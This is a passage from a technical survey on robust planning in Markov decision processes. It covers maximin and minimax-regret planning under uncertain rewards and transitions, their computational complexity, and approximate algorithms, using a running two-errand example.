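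The agent in their experiments had to reach a goal, so doing nothing was not the issue. The expert demonstrated on a 10-by-10 grid with four terrain types, and the agent then planned on a 50-by-50 grid with a fifth type that the expert had never encountered. The maximin policy avoided the fifth type completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. In a pole-balancing task with two unfamiliar blocks, an agent that learned from one expert kept away from both blocks. When a second expert's behaviour indicated that one of them was harmless, the agent moved over a wider range. The agent did not plan state by state in either task. It was cautious because the demonstrations did not determine the value of the unfamiliar features, and it became less cautious when the candidate set shrank.

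### Balls around a nominal reward

Gadot and colleagues limit the total distance from a nominal reward function $r_0$ to $\alpha$. They measure it with an $L_p$ norm, a family that includes the sum of absolute changes ($p=1$), Euclidean distance ($p=2$) and the largest single change ($p=\infty$). For these sets the worst case has a formula:

$$\min_{\|r-r_0\|_p\le\alpha}\mu\cdot r=\mu\cdot r_0-\alpha\|\mu\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

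This follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits how far a change of size $\alpha$ can lower a sum weighted by $\mu$. When $p=2$, the adversary lowers each reward in proportion to how often the agent collects it, so spreading visits more evenly reduces the penalty. A policy that divides its time evenly among 100 state-action pairs has a tenth of the penalty of one that stays at a single pair. When $p=\infty$, the penalty is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the robust policy is the best policy for $r_0$.

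The right-hand side of the formula is concave in $\mu$, so for a problem of moderate size the planner can maximise it over the flow polytope with standard convex optimisation. Gadot and colleagues instead improve the policy by gradient steps, which suit larger problems. Each step computes the current policy's frequencies, finds the worst-case reward function for them, and adjusts the policy to raise its return under that reward function. Value iteration would not work here, because changing the action at one state alters the frequencies, and therefore the worst-case rewards, everywhere.

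They state that the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$, for any $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. Their proof requires the robust return to be smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change arbitrarily fast. This fails for $p>2$, because the exponent $q$ is then below 2 and the second derivative of $\|\mu\|_q$ can grow without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero. The proof therefore supports the stated rate only for $p$ up to 2.

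A guarantee of slower convergence covers the remaining cases. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar gradient method reaches the optimum for any compact set of reward functions if the transitions are known and the agent has some chance of starting in every state. The bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ and contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ when $\gamma=0.9$, so it establishes convergence but gives little information about actual running times.

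A Euclidean ball is a coupled set, but it may have the wrong coupling. In the errands example, with only the two values uncertain, a ball centred on $(1,1)$, the average of A and B, needs a radius of about 2.83 to contain them both, so it also contains $(-1,-1)$. The worst case of doing both errands is then −2, as it was on the rectangular hull, and the maximin policy is to do nothing. Gadot and colleagues found coupled balls less conservative than rectangular sets in their experiments, but a planner with specific hypotheses about what someone wants loses information by replacing those hypotheses with a ball.

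### Deterministic policies

Some planners want a policy that never randomises. Grand-Clément notes that randomised policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. Ruling out randomisation makes maximin planning NP-hard, even with two candidate objectives and known, deterministic transitions.

The proof uses PARTITION, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ splits into two groups with equal sums. Each list corresponds to an MDP in which the agent passes through $n$ states in order and chooses action L or R in each. In state $i$, L gives reward $a_i$ under candidate 1 and nothing under candidate 2, and R does the reverse. (Dividing each reward by its discount makes its contribution to the return exactly $a_i$.) A deterministic policy sorts the numbers into two groups, and its returns under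 the two candidates are the groups' sums. These add up to the same total for every policy, so the lower return is at most half the total, and equals half exactly when the two groups have equal sums. An efficient algorithm for finding the best deterministic policy would therefore solve PARTITION efficiently.

With randomisation, the same problem is trivial because a fair coin toss in every state guarantees half the total. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9, this guarantees 8.5, while the best deterministic policy guarantees 8 by grouping 3 and 5 against 9. In this family of problems, requiring a deterministic policy lowers the guarantee by at most half of one state's number, because some optimal policy randomises in only one state, and the random choice there can be replaced with the better fixed choice.

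*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) proves a closely related result. Deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can meet a threshold on each of two objectives is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The proof uses the similar problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target.

Randomising removes the difficulty only because the transitions are known. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also uses a partition problem, but with several possible sets of transition probabilities. It proves that finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even among randomised policies.

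### Uncertain rewards and transitions together

Planners are often unsure of the transitions as well as the objective. The set of achievable frequencies then varies with the transitions, so the linear program no longer applies.

One source of difficulty is an adversary that can link a transition's probability to its reward. Grand-Clément proves NP-hardness by reduction from the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. The MDP has a starting state and one state for each point, where the agent stays forever and earns no further reward. There is only one action. The adversary chooses a probability distribution $x$ over the points, which determines where the agent goes. The reward for arriving at point $j$ is minus the total probability that $x$ gives to the points connected to $j$. Both the probabilities and the rewards are linear in $x$,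 so the uncertainty set is a polytope. It is also s-rectangular, since only the starting state is uncertain.

The expected reward is minus the chance that two independent draws from $x$ land on connected points. The adversary maximises that chance by spreading $x$ evenly over a largest clique. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the worst-case return is $-1+1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the number of points in a largest clique. For example, the worst-case return is $-2/3$ when the largest clique is a triangle. Computing the worst case of this single fixed policy therefore also determines the size of the largest clique.

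This reduction does not apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but planning with such rewards is still hard when the objectives are coupled and the transitions are uncertain. Kitamura and colleagues consider a finite list of coupled cost functions, which depend only on state and action, and a finite sa-rectangular set of transitions. Robust value iteration easily handles the transitions when there is one cost function, and a linear program easily handles the list when the transitions are known. With both, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard. For $\gamma=0.9$, where total costs range from 0 to 10, this holds for any error below about 0.37. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. The worst case of any given policy is easy to compute in this setting, so the hardness comes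 entirely from searching for a good policy.

Gradient methods can also fail. Kitamura and colleagues construct an MDP with three states, two actions and two possible sets of transition probabilities. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first makes it worse, so a gradient method that starts there stays near it. The example refutes earlier claims that such methods always reach the optimum.

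A planner in this position has to give something up. It can plan with a single estimate of the transitions, which keeps the coupling between objectives but leaves the agent exposed to errors in the estimate. It can also keep both kinds of uncertainty and replace the candidate objectives with their rectangular hull, but then an agent facing the two errands once again does nothing.

### Very large state spaces

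The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are over a billion states, so the program is too large to write out in full.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, treat the problem as a game in which the planner chooses among deterministic policies and the adversary among cost functions. Their example is a robot that plans a path while an adversary places sensors along possible routes. Their method starts with a few policies and a few cost functions, rather than a complete list of either, and solves the small game between them. It then uses an ordinary MDP solver to find the best policy against the adversary's current mixture, finds the adversary's best reply to the planner's mixture, and adds both to the game. It repeats these steps until neither side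 can improve. On the path-planning problem, McMahan and colleagues report that their algorithms ran at least ten times faster than solving the linear program directly.

The repeated game of Huang and colleagues takes the same approach, and their bound on the number of rounds depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Both methods reduce maximin planning to a series of ordinary planning problems, so their accuracy is limited by the solver's. Huang and colleagues extend their guarantee to solvers with a known, controllable error. Reinforcement learning on a large problem seldom comes with such an error bound, and without one the computed guarantee may be wrong.

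These methods also produce a mixture of whole policies. Converting it into one stationary policy requires the state-action frequencies, which may be infeasible to compute, so the agent would draw one policy at the start and follow it throughout. Its expected return under each candidate is the same as that of the stationary policy, but the outcomes can vary much more. In the coin-toss example, an agent that tosses once and repeats the same action forever gets either the full reward in every period or nothing, while an agent that tosses in every period collects close to half the full reward over a long run.

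Gadot and colleagues offer an alternative for large problems, in which the agent learns approximations of its policy, values and frequencies together. The method needs experience only with the nominal reward function, and they ran it on a simulated four-legged robot. They only sketch a convergence argument for this version, and it covers only the limit of unlimited training, so an agent trained for a finite time has no computed worst-case return to rely on.

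## Why minimax regret is hard to compute

Researchers use the term "minimax regret" for several different problems. Papers often describe minimax regret as NP-hard, but an ordinary linear program solves one of these problems. The difficulty depends on whether the rewards or the transitions are uncertain, how the planner describes the candidate set, and whether the policy may randomise.

### A list of candidate rewards

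Suppose the planner knows the transitions and has a list of candidates $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The best return that any policy can earn under candidate $i$ is $V_i^*=\max_g g\cdot r_i$. This number does not depend on what the planner decides to do, so the planner can compute it in advance by solving one ordinary MDP per candidate. The remaining task is to minimise the largest shortfall:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\mu,\,\delta}\quad & \delta\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \delta\ge V_i^*-\mu\cdot r_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,K,\\ & \mu\ \text{satisfies the flow equations},\\ & \mu\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

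Xu (2009) derives this program in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. It is the same size as the maximin program and adds only the constants $V_i^*$. It is equivalent to subtracting a constant from each candidate's rewards, so that the best policy for that candidate is worth zero, and then solving the maximin program. The same bound on how much the policy must randomise therefore applies. The program also covers every weighted average of the listed candidates, because a fixed policy's regret is a convex function of the rewards and so is largest at one of the listed candidates.

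In the errand example, the best policy for candidate A does only errand 1 and earns 3, and the best policy for B does only errand 2 and earns 3. The regrets are as follows.

| Policy | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Errand 1 only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Errand 2 only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Do both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Randomising does not improve on doing both errands. If the agent does them with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, its two regrets sum to $6-2x_1-2x_2$, which is at least 2, so the larger one is at least 1. Minimax regret and exact maximin therefore agree here.

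The dual program gives another way to check the answer. It chooses weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and its value is

$$\max_{w\ge0}\Big[\sum_i w_iV_i^*-\max_{\mu}\,\mu\cdot\sum_i w_i r_i\Big].$$

If the weights are a prior, the first term is the agent's best expected return when it learns the true candidate before acting, and the second is its best expected return when it doesn't. Minimax regret is therefore the expected gain from learning the true candidate, under the prior that makes this gain largest. With equal weights on A and B, the expected return is 3 for an informed agent and at most 2 for an uninformed one, so every policy has a maximum regret of at least 1.

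In an example from Xu, maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices. One action has a reward between 0 and 3, and another has a reward between 1 and 2. Maximin selects the second action, which guarantees a reward of 1 but has a regret of 2 if the rewards are 3 and 1. Minimax regret selects between the actions by a fair coin toss, which lowers the largest expected regret to 1.

Without randomisation, the problem is NP-hard even with two candidates. The PARTITION argument for maximin applies unchanged, because the best policy under each candidate collects the sum of all the numbers, so the largest regret is that sum minus the smaller of the two groups' totals.

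### Rewards described by inequalities

The linear program needs a list. When feedback gives the planner a polytope $\mathcal{R}=\{r:Cr\ge b\}$ instead, the largest regret of a policy with frequencies $\mu$ is

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big[V^*(r)-\mu\cdot r\big],\qquad V^*(r)=\max_g g\cdot r.$$

The function $V^*$ is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the linear term $\mu\cdot r$. Minimising a convex function is usually manageable because any local minimum is also a global minimum. Maximising one can be much harder because it may have many local maxima with different values.

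In the errands example, the regret of doing nothing has two peaks as the rewards move along the line from A to B. The errands are worth $3-4t$ and $-1+4t$, where $t$ goes from 0 at A to 1 at B, and the regret is the total value of the errands with positive value. It is 3 at A, falls to 2 when $t$ reaches one quarter, stays at 2 until three quarters, and climbs back to 3 at B. A local search for the highest regret that starts in the middle finds no improvement nearby. With more errands, the number of peaks can grow exponentially.

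Maximin avoids this problem because a policy's return is linear in the rewards. Regret brings in a rival, the policy that would have been best under the worst-case rewards, and the planner must find the rival and the rewards together:

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R},\;g}\; r\cdot(g-\mu)$$

where $g$ ranges over the achievable frequencies. If either $r$ or $g$ is fixed, this is a linear program. With both unknown, the objective multiplies unknown rewards by unknown frequencies, and Regan and Boutilier point out that the resulting quadratic program is not convex.

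A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so the planner could in principle list the corners and apply the program for a finite list to them. This works when there are few corners, but their number can grow exponentially, as it does for the hull in the longer errand task.

Xu identifies another easy case, in which only a few deterministic policies are each optimal for some reward function in the set. Regret needs to be measured only against these policies. For each one, a linear program finds the rewards that maximize regret, and duality combines these programs into a single one of moderate size.

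The hard part of computing minimax regret is finding the largest regret of a given policy. For fixed $r$ and $g$ the regret is linear in $\mu$, so the largest regret, which the planner wants to minimise, is a convex function of $\mu$. If a routine could compute the largest regret of any proposed policy, along with the rewards that cause it, standard convex optimisation could find the best policy. Most of the computation in minimax regret algorithms therefore goes into evaluating policies.

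### What Xu and Mannor proved

Researchers usually trace the hardness claim to a 2009 conference paper by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor. The paper's theorem is that deciding whether a given policy's largest regret is at least 1 is NP-complete when the transitions are known and the reward polytope is given by inequalities. Xu's thesis of the same year contains the full proof.

The proof starts from integer feasibility, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a system of inequalities $Hx\le h$ has a solution in which every $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The corresponding MDP offers a safe action with a known reward of −1, and the policy under evaluation takes it. The alternative leads to $n$ states. In state $i$ the agent has two actions, with rewards $-x_i$ and $-(1-x_i)$, where the $x_i$ are unknown numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy $Hx\le h$.

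A rival who knows $x$ takes the better action in each state and loses the smaller of $x_i$ and $1-x_i$. That loss is zero only if $x_i$ is 0 or 1. So the rival can earn 0 overall, and the safe policy has a regret of 1, exactly when the inequalities have a solution in zeros and ones.

This proof covers only coupled sets, because the two rewards in each state must sum to −1 and the inequalities $Hx\le h$ link different states. Without those inequalities, the puzzle is trivial, since setting every $x_i$ to 0 always works. The theorem therefore does not establish whether minimax regret is hard to compute when each reward has its own independent interval.

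The theorem is also about evaluating a given policy, although Xu presents it as showing that finding the best one is intractable. A small addition to the construction extends the result to computing the minimax regret. Suppose the agent incurs an unknown penalty, between 0 and a large number $M$, for leaving the safe action. Any policy that leaves with more than a tiny probability then risks a large regret. If the integer feasibility problem has a solution, every policy has a largest regret of at least $1-1/M$. If it has none, always playing safe has a largest regret of at most $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive margin that depends on the size of the numbers in $H$ and $h$. When $M$ is larger than $1/\varepsilon$, the minimax regret is higher in the first case than in the second, and $M$ still has a manageable number of digits. An efficient way to compute the minimax regret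 would therefore solve integer feasibility efficiently too.

The theorem implies that low regret is hard to guarantee. A reward function and a rival policy are enough to prove that a policy's regret is at least 1, and a computer can check that proof quickly. Nobody knows a general way to write a comparably short proof that the regret is below 1. Certifying that a policy's regret is below a threshold is among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

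### Independent intervals

Averbakh and Lebedev proved that computing minimax regret is NP-hard for linear programs whose objective coefficients vary independently, each within its own interval. But planning in an MDP is a special case of linear programming, so minimax regret could be easier to compute there.

In this case it is not. Max-cut is the NP-hard problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. We can turn any network into an MDP with independent reward intervals. The agent starts at a random point and chooses left or right. Each link has a direction, from point $i$ to point $j$, and its own state. Choosing left at $i$ or right at $j$ leads to that state with the same small probability. If the agent doesn't reach a link's state, the task ends. The reward in each link's state lies anywhere between −1 and 1, and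 all other rewards are zero.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at every point. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the rival chooses left at point $i$ and 0 if it chooses right. In suitable units, the agent visits the link's state $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ times and the rival visits it $z_i+1-z_j$ times, a difference of $z_i-z_j$. If the rival makes the same choice at both points, the difference is zero and the link's reward does not matter. If it makes different choices, the worst-case reward is 1 when the rival visits more often and −1 when it visits less often, so the link adds one unit to the regret either way. The coin-tossing policy's largest regret is therefore the size of the largest cut.

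No policy has a smaller largest regret than tossing a coin. Swapping left and right and reversing the sign of every reward leaves the problem unchanged, so a policy and its mirror image have the same largest regret. Their average is the coin toss, and by convexity its largest regret is no higher than theirs. The minimax regret is therefore the coin toss's largest regret, so computing it is NP-hard for independent intervals, even in a task with two steps. Because the best policy in this example is obvious and only its regret is hard to compute, the example leaves open whether a planner could find good policies efficiently without being able to evaluate them.

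The example also shows why independence helps maximin but not regret. Under maximin, the worst reward at each link is −1 whatever happens elsewhere, but under regret it depends on what the rival does at two points, each of which may belong to many links. Regan and Boutilier reject a state-by-state recursion for regret because it lets the adversary set the rewards independently at each stage. With intervals, the adversary does have that freedom, but it must still use the same rewards for the agent and the rival.

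Some interval problems are easy if the planner may randomise. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin study problems in which a solution is a set of chosen items, as a route is a set of roads. Minimax regret is NP-hard for most of these problems when the planner must commit to one solution, including many that are easy when the costs are known. If the planner may randomise, minimax regret can be solved efficiently whenever the problem with known costs can be.

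The same reason applies to an MDP with a fixed start, deterministic transitions and no repeated states. Suppose the agent takes an action with probability $m$, and the action's discounted reward lies between $l$ and $h$. If the rival takes the action, the worst reward is $h$ and the contribution to regret is $h(1-m)$. If it does not, the worst reward is $l$ and the contribution is $-lm$. Each contribution depends only on whether the rival takes that action, so finding the worst rival is an ordinary planning problem. In the max-cut example, the rival can visit a link's state with three different frequencies, and the contribution is no longer a simple sum over its choices.

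On the rectangular hull of the two errands, each errand is worth anything from −1 to 3. If an agent does an errand with probability $x$, its largest regret is $3(1-x)$ if the rival does the errand and $x$ if the rival skips it. These are equal at $x=\tfrac34$, so the agent minimizes its largest regret by doing each errand with probability $\tfrac34$. Its largest regret over both errands is then 1.5. A maximin agent on the same hull does neither errand.

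### A list of possible transition models

When the transitions are uncertain, a finite list no longer makes the problem easy. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study a planner who prepares $k$ policies in advance and picks one after learning which model is true. With $k=1$ this is the usual minimax-regret problem, which they prove is NP-hard for deterministic stationary policies.

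The proof uses 3-SAT. An instance has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions, such as "$a$ is true or $b$ is false or $c$ is true". The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The MDPs have one state per variable, in a fixed order, and in each state the agent chooses true or false. Each clause has its own transition model. If the agent's choice satisfies the clause, the agent moves to a success state and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it moves to the next variable, or fails if no variables remain.

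A deterministic stationary policy therefore corresponds to a truth assignment, and it succeeds in a clause's model exactly when that assignment satisfies the clause. Since the best policy for any single clause always succeeds, a policy with zero regret in every model exists exactly when the whole formula is satisfiable. Lutz and colleagues value success at 1 regardless of when it occurs, which overlooks the discount factor $\gamma$. Multiplying the reward for success at the $i$-th variable by $1/\gamma^{\,i-1}$ corrects this.

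The same construction proves that the problem is also NP-hard for randomised policies. A randomised policy with zero regret must satisfy every clause with certainty, so picking any action it might take in each state gives a satisfying assignment. By contrast, when the rewards are given as a list, allowing randomised policies makes the problem a linear program.

Maximin and expected value are NP-hard too, because a policy earns 1 in the worst model, or 1 on average over the models, only if it satisfies every clause. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models of the parameters*, also report that maximising a weighted average of returns over several models is NP-hard. Averaging rewards gives an ordinary MDP, but the average return over several transition models is generally not the return in any single MDP with the same states.

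### Rectangular transitions

For maximin, uncertain transitions are usually handled by assuming a rectangular set and using the robust Bellman equation. This approach fails for regret because the two policies being compared pass through the same uncertain transitions. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, encountered this difficulty in a simpler setting, where the planner compares its policy with one fixed baseline. They show that if the planner knows the transitions for every action the baseline takes, the baseline's return is a constant and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. They state that the problem is NP-hard without that knowledge, even with sa-rectangular sets.

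In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier proof relied on restricting the policies, and they give a proof without that restriction. They first consider the largest gap between the returns of two given policies. If the policies share no uncertain transitions, the planner can compute each worst case separately and efficiently. If they share some, certifying that the gap stays below a threshold is coNP-hard.

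Their proof again encodes a logical formula. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, the adversary sets a truth value separately for each appearance of a variable, and can give the same variable different values in different clauses. One policy checks whether every clause contains a condition that is true under the values set in that clause. The other picks a variable at random and checks whether all its copies agree. The rewards make the gap between the policies largest when both checks succeed, which is possible exactly when a single consistent assignment satisfies the formula. Comparing the policies therefore links the copies of each variable, even though the uncertainty set lets them vary independently. To turn this into a result about regret, Engelen and colleagues modify the MDP so that the first policy is optimal in every model.

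Loops add a numerical difficulty. In an example with $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the agent reaches a detour with unknown probability $x$ and otherwise reaches a goal worth 2. One policy returns from the detour to the start and tries again, while the other gets nothing more. Their returns differ by

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x},$$

which is zero at both ends of the interval and largest at $x=4-2\sqrt3$, about 0.54, where it equals $7-4\sqrt3$, about 0.07. The worst case is therefore an irrational number inside the interval, so checking the corners would miss it.

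Engelen and colleagues combine many such loops to show that computing regret is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. Two different sums may agree to a great many digits, and nobody knows an efficient method that always decides which is larger.

These results concern evaluation. Engelen and colleagues prove that finding the best randomised policy with sa-rectangular transitions is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, even when each uncertain transition only divides its probability between two possible next states. For deterministic stationary policies in tasks without loops, they prove that the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class one level above NP. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice works against every reply, where the choices and replies are finite strings of bits. Here the choice is a policy, and the reply is a transition model together with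 a rival policy.

Coupled transition sets are harder still, as far as anyone knows. The same unknown probability can appear at several transitions, so a chain of three transitions can succeed with probability $p_1p_2p_3$, and a random choice among such chains can produce any polynomial. Certifying a given policy's regret is then as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables. Problems that reduce to this decision form the class $\forall\mathbb{R}$, and Engelen and colleagues prove that certifying regret is complete for it, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

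Finding the best randomised policy is at least as hard. It belongs to $\exists\forall\mathbb{R}$, the class of questions about whether some real numbers make an inequality hold for all values of certain others, but it is not known whether it is among the hardest problems in that class. All these problems lie in PSPACE, so a computer can solve them using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, but it may take exponential time.

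### Complexity by type of problem

The table covers the planning problems discussed so far. "Efficient" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. If the algorithm uses value iteration, this assumes a fixed discount factor. The hardness results are for worst-case instances and exact or nearly exact answers.

| What is uncertain | How the set is given | Policies allowed | Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
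| Rewards | List with a prior | Any | Expected value | Efficient: one ordinary MDP |
| Rewards | List | Randomised | Maximin | Efficient: one linear program |
| Rewards | List | Randomised | Minimax regret | Efficient: one MDP per candidate, then one linear program |
| Rewards | List of two or more | Deterministic | Maximin or minimax regret | NP-hard |
| Rewards | Coupled inequalities | Randomised | Maximin | Efficient: one linear program |
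| Rewards | Coupled inequalities | Randomised | Minimax regret | NP-hard, even to evaluate one policy |
| Rewards | Independent intervals | Randomised | Minimax regret | NP-hard; efficient for a fixed start, deterministic transitions and no repeated states |
| Transitions | List | Deterministic or randomised | Any of the three | NP-hard |
| Transitions | sa-rectangular polytope | Randomised | Maximin | Efficient: robust value iteration |
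| Transitions | sa-rectangular polytope | Randomised | Minimax regret | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Transitions | Coupled polytope | Randomised | Maximin | NP-hard, even to evaluate one policy |
| Transitions | Coupled polytope | Randomised | Minimax regret | At least as hard as every problem in $\forall\mathbb{R}$ |
| Both | List of rewards, sa-rectangular transitions | Randomised | Maximin | NP-hard, even approximately |

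## Algorithms for minimax regret

Most versions of minimax regret are NP-hard, so a planner must either run an exact search that may take very long or use an approximation. If the approximation underestimates a policy's maximum regret, the agent may go ahead with a policy it should have rejected, while an overestimate may lead it to do nothing or ask for help when it already has an acceptable plan. An approximation can also pick the wrong policy, which may be more or less cautious than the best one.

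### Constraint generation

When inequalities describe the possible rewards, the linear program for a list of candidates needs one constraint for every corner of the reward polytope. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by adding constraints only as needed. Their method takes an MDP with known transitions and a bounded reward polytope, and alternates between two programs. The master program finds the policy whose largest regret is smallest over a short list of reward functions. The subproblem searches the whole polytope for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. If this regret is no larger than the master program's value, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the planner adds the reward function to the list and repeats.

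In the errand example, suppose the polytope contains A, B and their averages, and the list starts with A alone. The master program selects only errand 1, which has no regret under A. The subproblem finds B, under which this policy has a regret of 4. With both candidates on the list, the master program selects both errands, with a regret of 1. The subproblem finds no candidate that gives a higher regret, so the search ends.

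The master program includes only some of the reward functions, so its value is a lower bound on the true minimax regret. The subproblem finds the largest regret of an actual policy, which is an upper bound. A planner who stops early therefore has a guarantee on that policy's regret, and the gap between the bounds is the most that further computation could reduce it.

The subproblem takes almost all the computing time. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair records whether the rival policy takes that action in that state. For the actions it does not take, a large constant switches off the constraint that would otherwise set the state's value. Solvers for such programs are well developed, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

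Regan and Boutilier tested the method on random MDPs with independent reward intervals. On 20 problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the two programs' values shrank quickly at first. Computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and they concluded that exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs.

For larger problems, the yes-or-no variables can take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. The planner keeps the reward function from this program's solution and solves the MDP for it to find the policy's actual regret under that reward function. The resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent. In a task of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and ten actions, each minimax-regret computation took less than three seconds.

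Any reward function this shortcut finds is a real candidate, but it may miss a more damaging one, so its estimate of regret is either correct or too low. An agent that relies on a low estimate is less cautious than it should be, though its policy is not necessarily bolder, because the missed reward function may be one that penalizes inaction. The fractional program's optimal value is never too low but can be too high, because fractional choices give the rival options that no real policy has. A planner who needs a safe figure could use that value, though the large constants may make it far too high.

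### Policies that are optimal for some reward function

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for some reward function in the set. As in the easy case that Xu identified, the planner needs to measure regret only against these policies, using one linear program for each. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) explains that these programs can replace the mixed-integer subproblem in constraint generation.

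If a set of reward functions is convex, the minimax-regret policy is optimal for at least one of them. Otherwise, because maximin equals minimax, some other policy would do better under every reward function in the set and so have a smaller maximum regret. The minimax-regret policy can therefore be to do nothing only if doing nothing is optimal for some reward function in the set. Doing nothing is not optimal for any average of candidates A and B, but it is optimal for the reward function in their rectangular hull that makes both errands bad.

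The difficulty is finding all the nondominated policies. An earlier algorithm, πWitness, takes each policy found so far and tries changing its action in one state. It then uses a linear program to find a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy already found. Each new policy adds a constraint to the program, so the search slows down as more policies are found.

Oh and Kim use the geometry of the reward polytope instead. The reward functions for which a given policy is optimal form a region with flat sides, because a policy is optimal if no single action improves on it, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality. Together, the regions of the nondominated policies fill the polytope. The algorithm picks a reward function, solves the MDP, and computes the boundaries of the optimal policy's region. For each boundary, it uses a small linear program to look for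 a reward function just beyond it. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward function and adds any new policy to the list. The search ends when no boundary leads to a new policy.

On the line from A to B, a search that starts at A finds the policy of doing only errand 1. A quarter of the way along, errand 2 becomes worthwhile, and the optimal policy changes to doing both. Three quarters of the way along, errand 1 stops being worthwhile, and the optimal policy changes to doing only errand 2. There are three nondominated policies, and doing nothing is not among them.

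The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and proportional to the number of nondominated policies. This does not contradict NP-hardness, because there can be as many nondominated policies as deterministic policies. In practice, the number of nondominated policies depends heavily on how many independent quantities describe the unknown rewards. In Oh and Kim's random problems with 64 states and five actions, the average was about 1,250 with three unknown quantities and about 10,700 with four.

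The approximate version of the geometric method follows random straight lines through the polytope and records the policies whose regions they cross. On the problems with four unknown quantities, it came within 1 per cent of the exact minimax regret in about 33 seconds, after finding only 842 policies. When both methods stopped at an error of 5 per cent, the approximate version took 26 seconds and πWitness took 243. πWitness needed far fewer policies to reach that error, so a better order of search might speed up the geometric method. The approximation measures regret only against the policies it finds, so missing some of them also makes it underestimate regret and makes the agent less cautious.

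### Sampled models and mixed-integer programming

The methods described so far require known transitions. In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues allow the transitions to be uncertain too. They replace the full set of possibilities with a sample of complete MDPs and minimise the largest regret over the sample. Each sampled MDP specifies all the rewards and transitions together, so the method preserves any coupling between states. The task has a fixed number of steps, and the policy may depend on the step as well as the state.

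The planner writes down the policy's value in every sampled MDP as a set of equations. These equations multiply the probability of taking an action by the value of taking it, and both are unknown. If the policy is deterministic, the probability is 0 or 1 and a mixed-integer program represents the product exactly. For randomised policies, the method uses the identity

$$xy=\Big(\frac{x+y}{2}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{x-y}{2}\Big)^2$$

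and approximates each square with straight-line segments. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, bound the resulting error in regret. It can be positive or negative, and it shrinks as the planner uses more segments. On its own, then, it makes the agent neither more nor less cautious in any predictable way.

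A sample of MDPs may omit the one in which the policy does worst, so the largest regret over the sample can be lower than the largest regret over the full set, but never higher. An agent that relies on the sample is therefore less cautious. To reduce this underestimate, the planner generates many MDPs and keeps a few whose optimal policies differ as much as possible. On a 4-by-4 grid, the largest regret over 15 MDPs chosen this way was within 10 per cent of the largest regret over 250 test MDPs.

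The program is slow. The 2017 experiments used grids representing a disaster area with uncertain obstacles and rewards. On grids with 24 or more states, the version for randomised policies could not get within 5 per cent of a proven optimum in an hour.

### Cumulative expected myopic regret

The same researchers proposed a measure that is easier to compute. Cumulative expected myopic regret compares each reward with the best immediate reward available in the same state, and adds up the shortfalls:

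$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\Big(\max_a r(s_t,a)-r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

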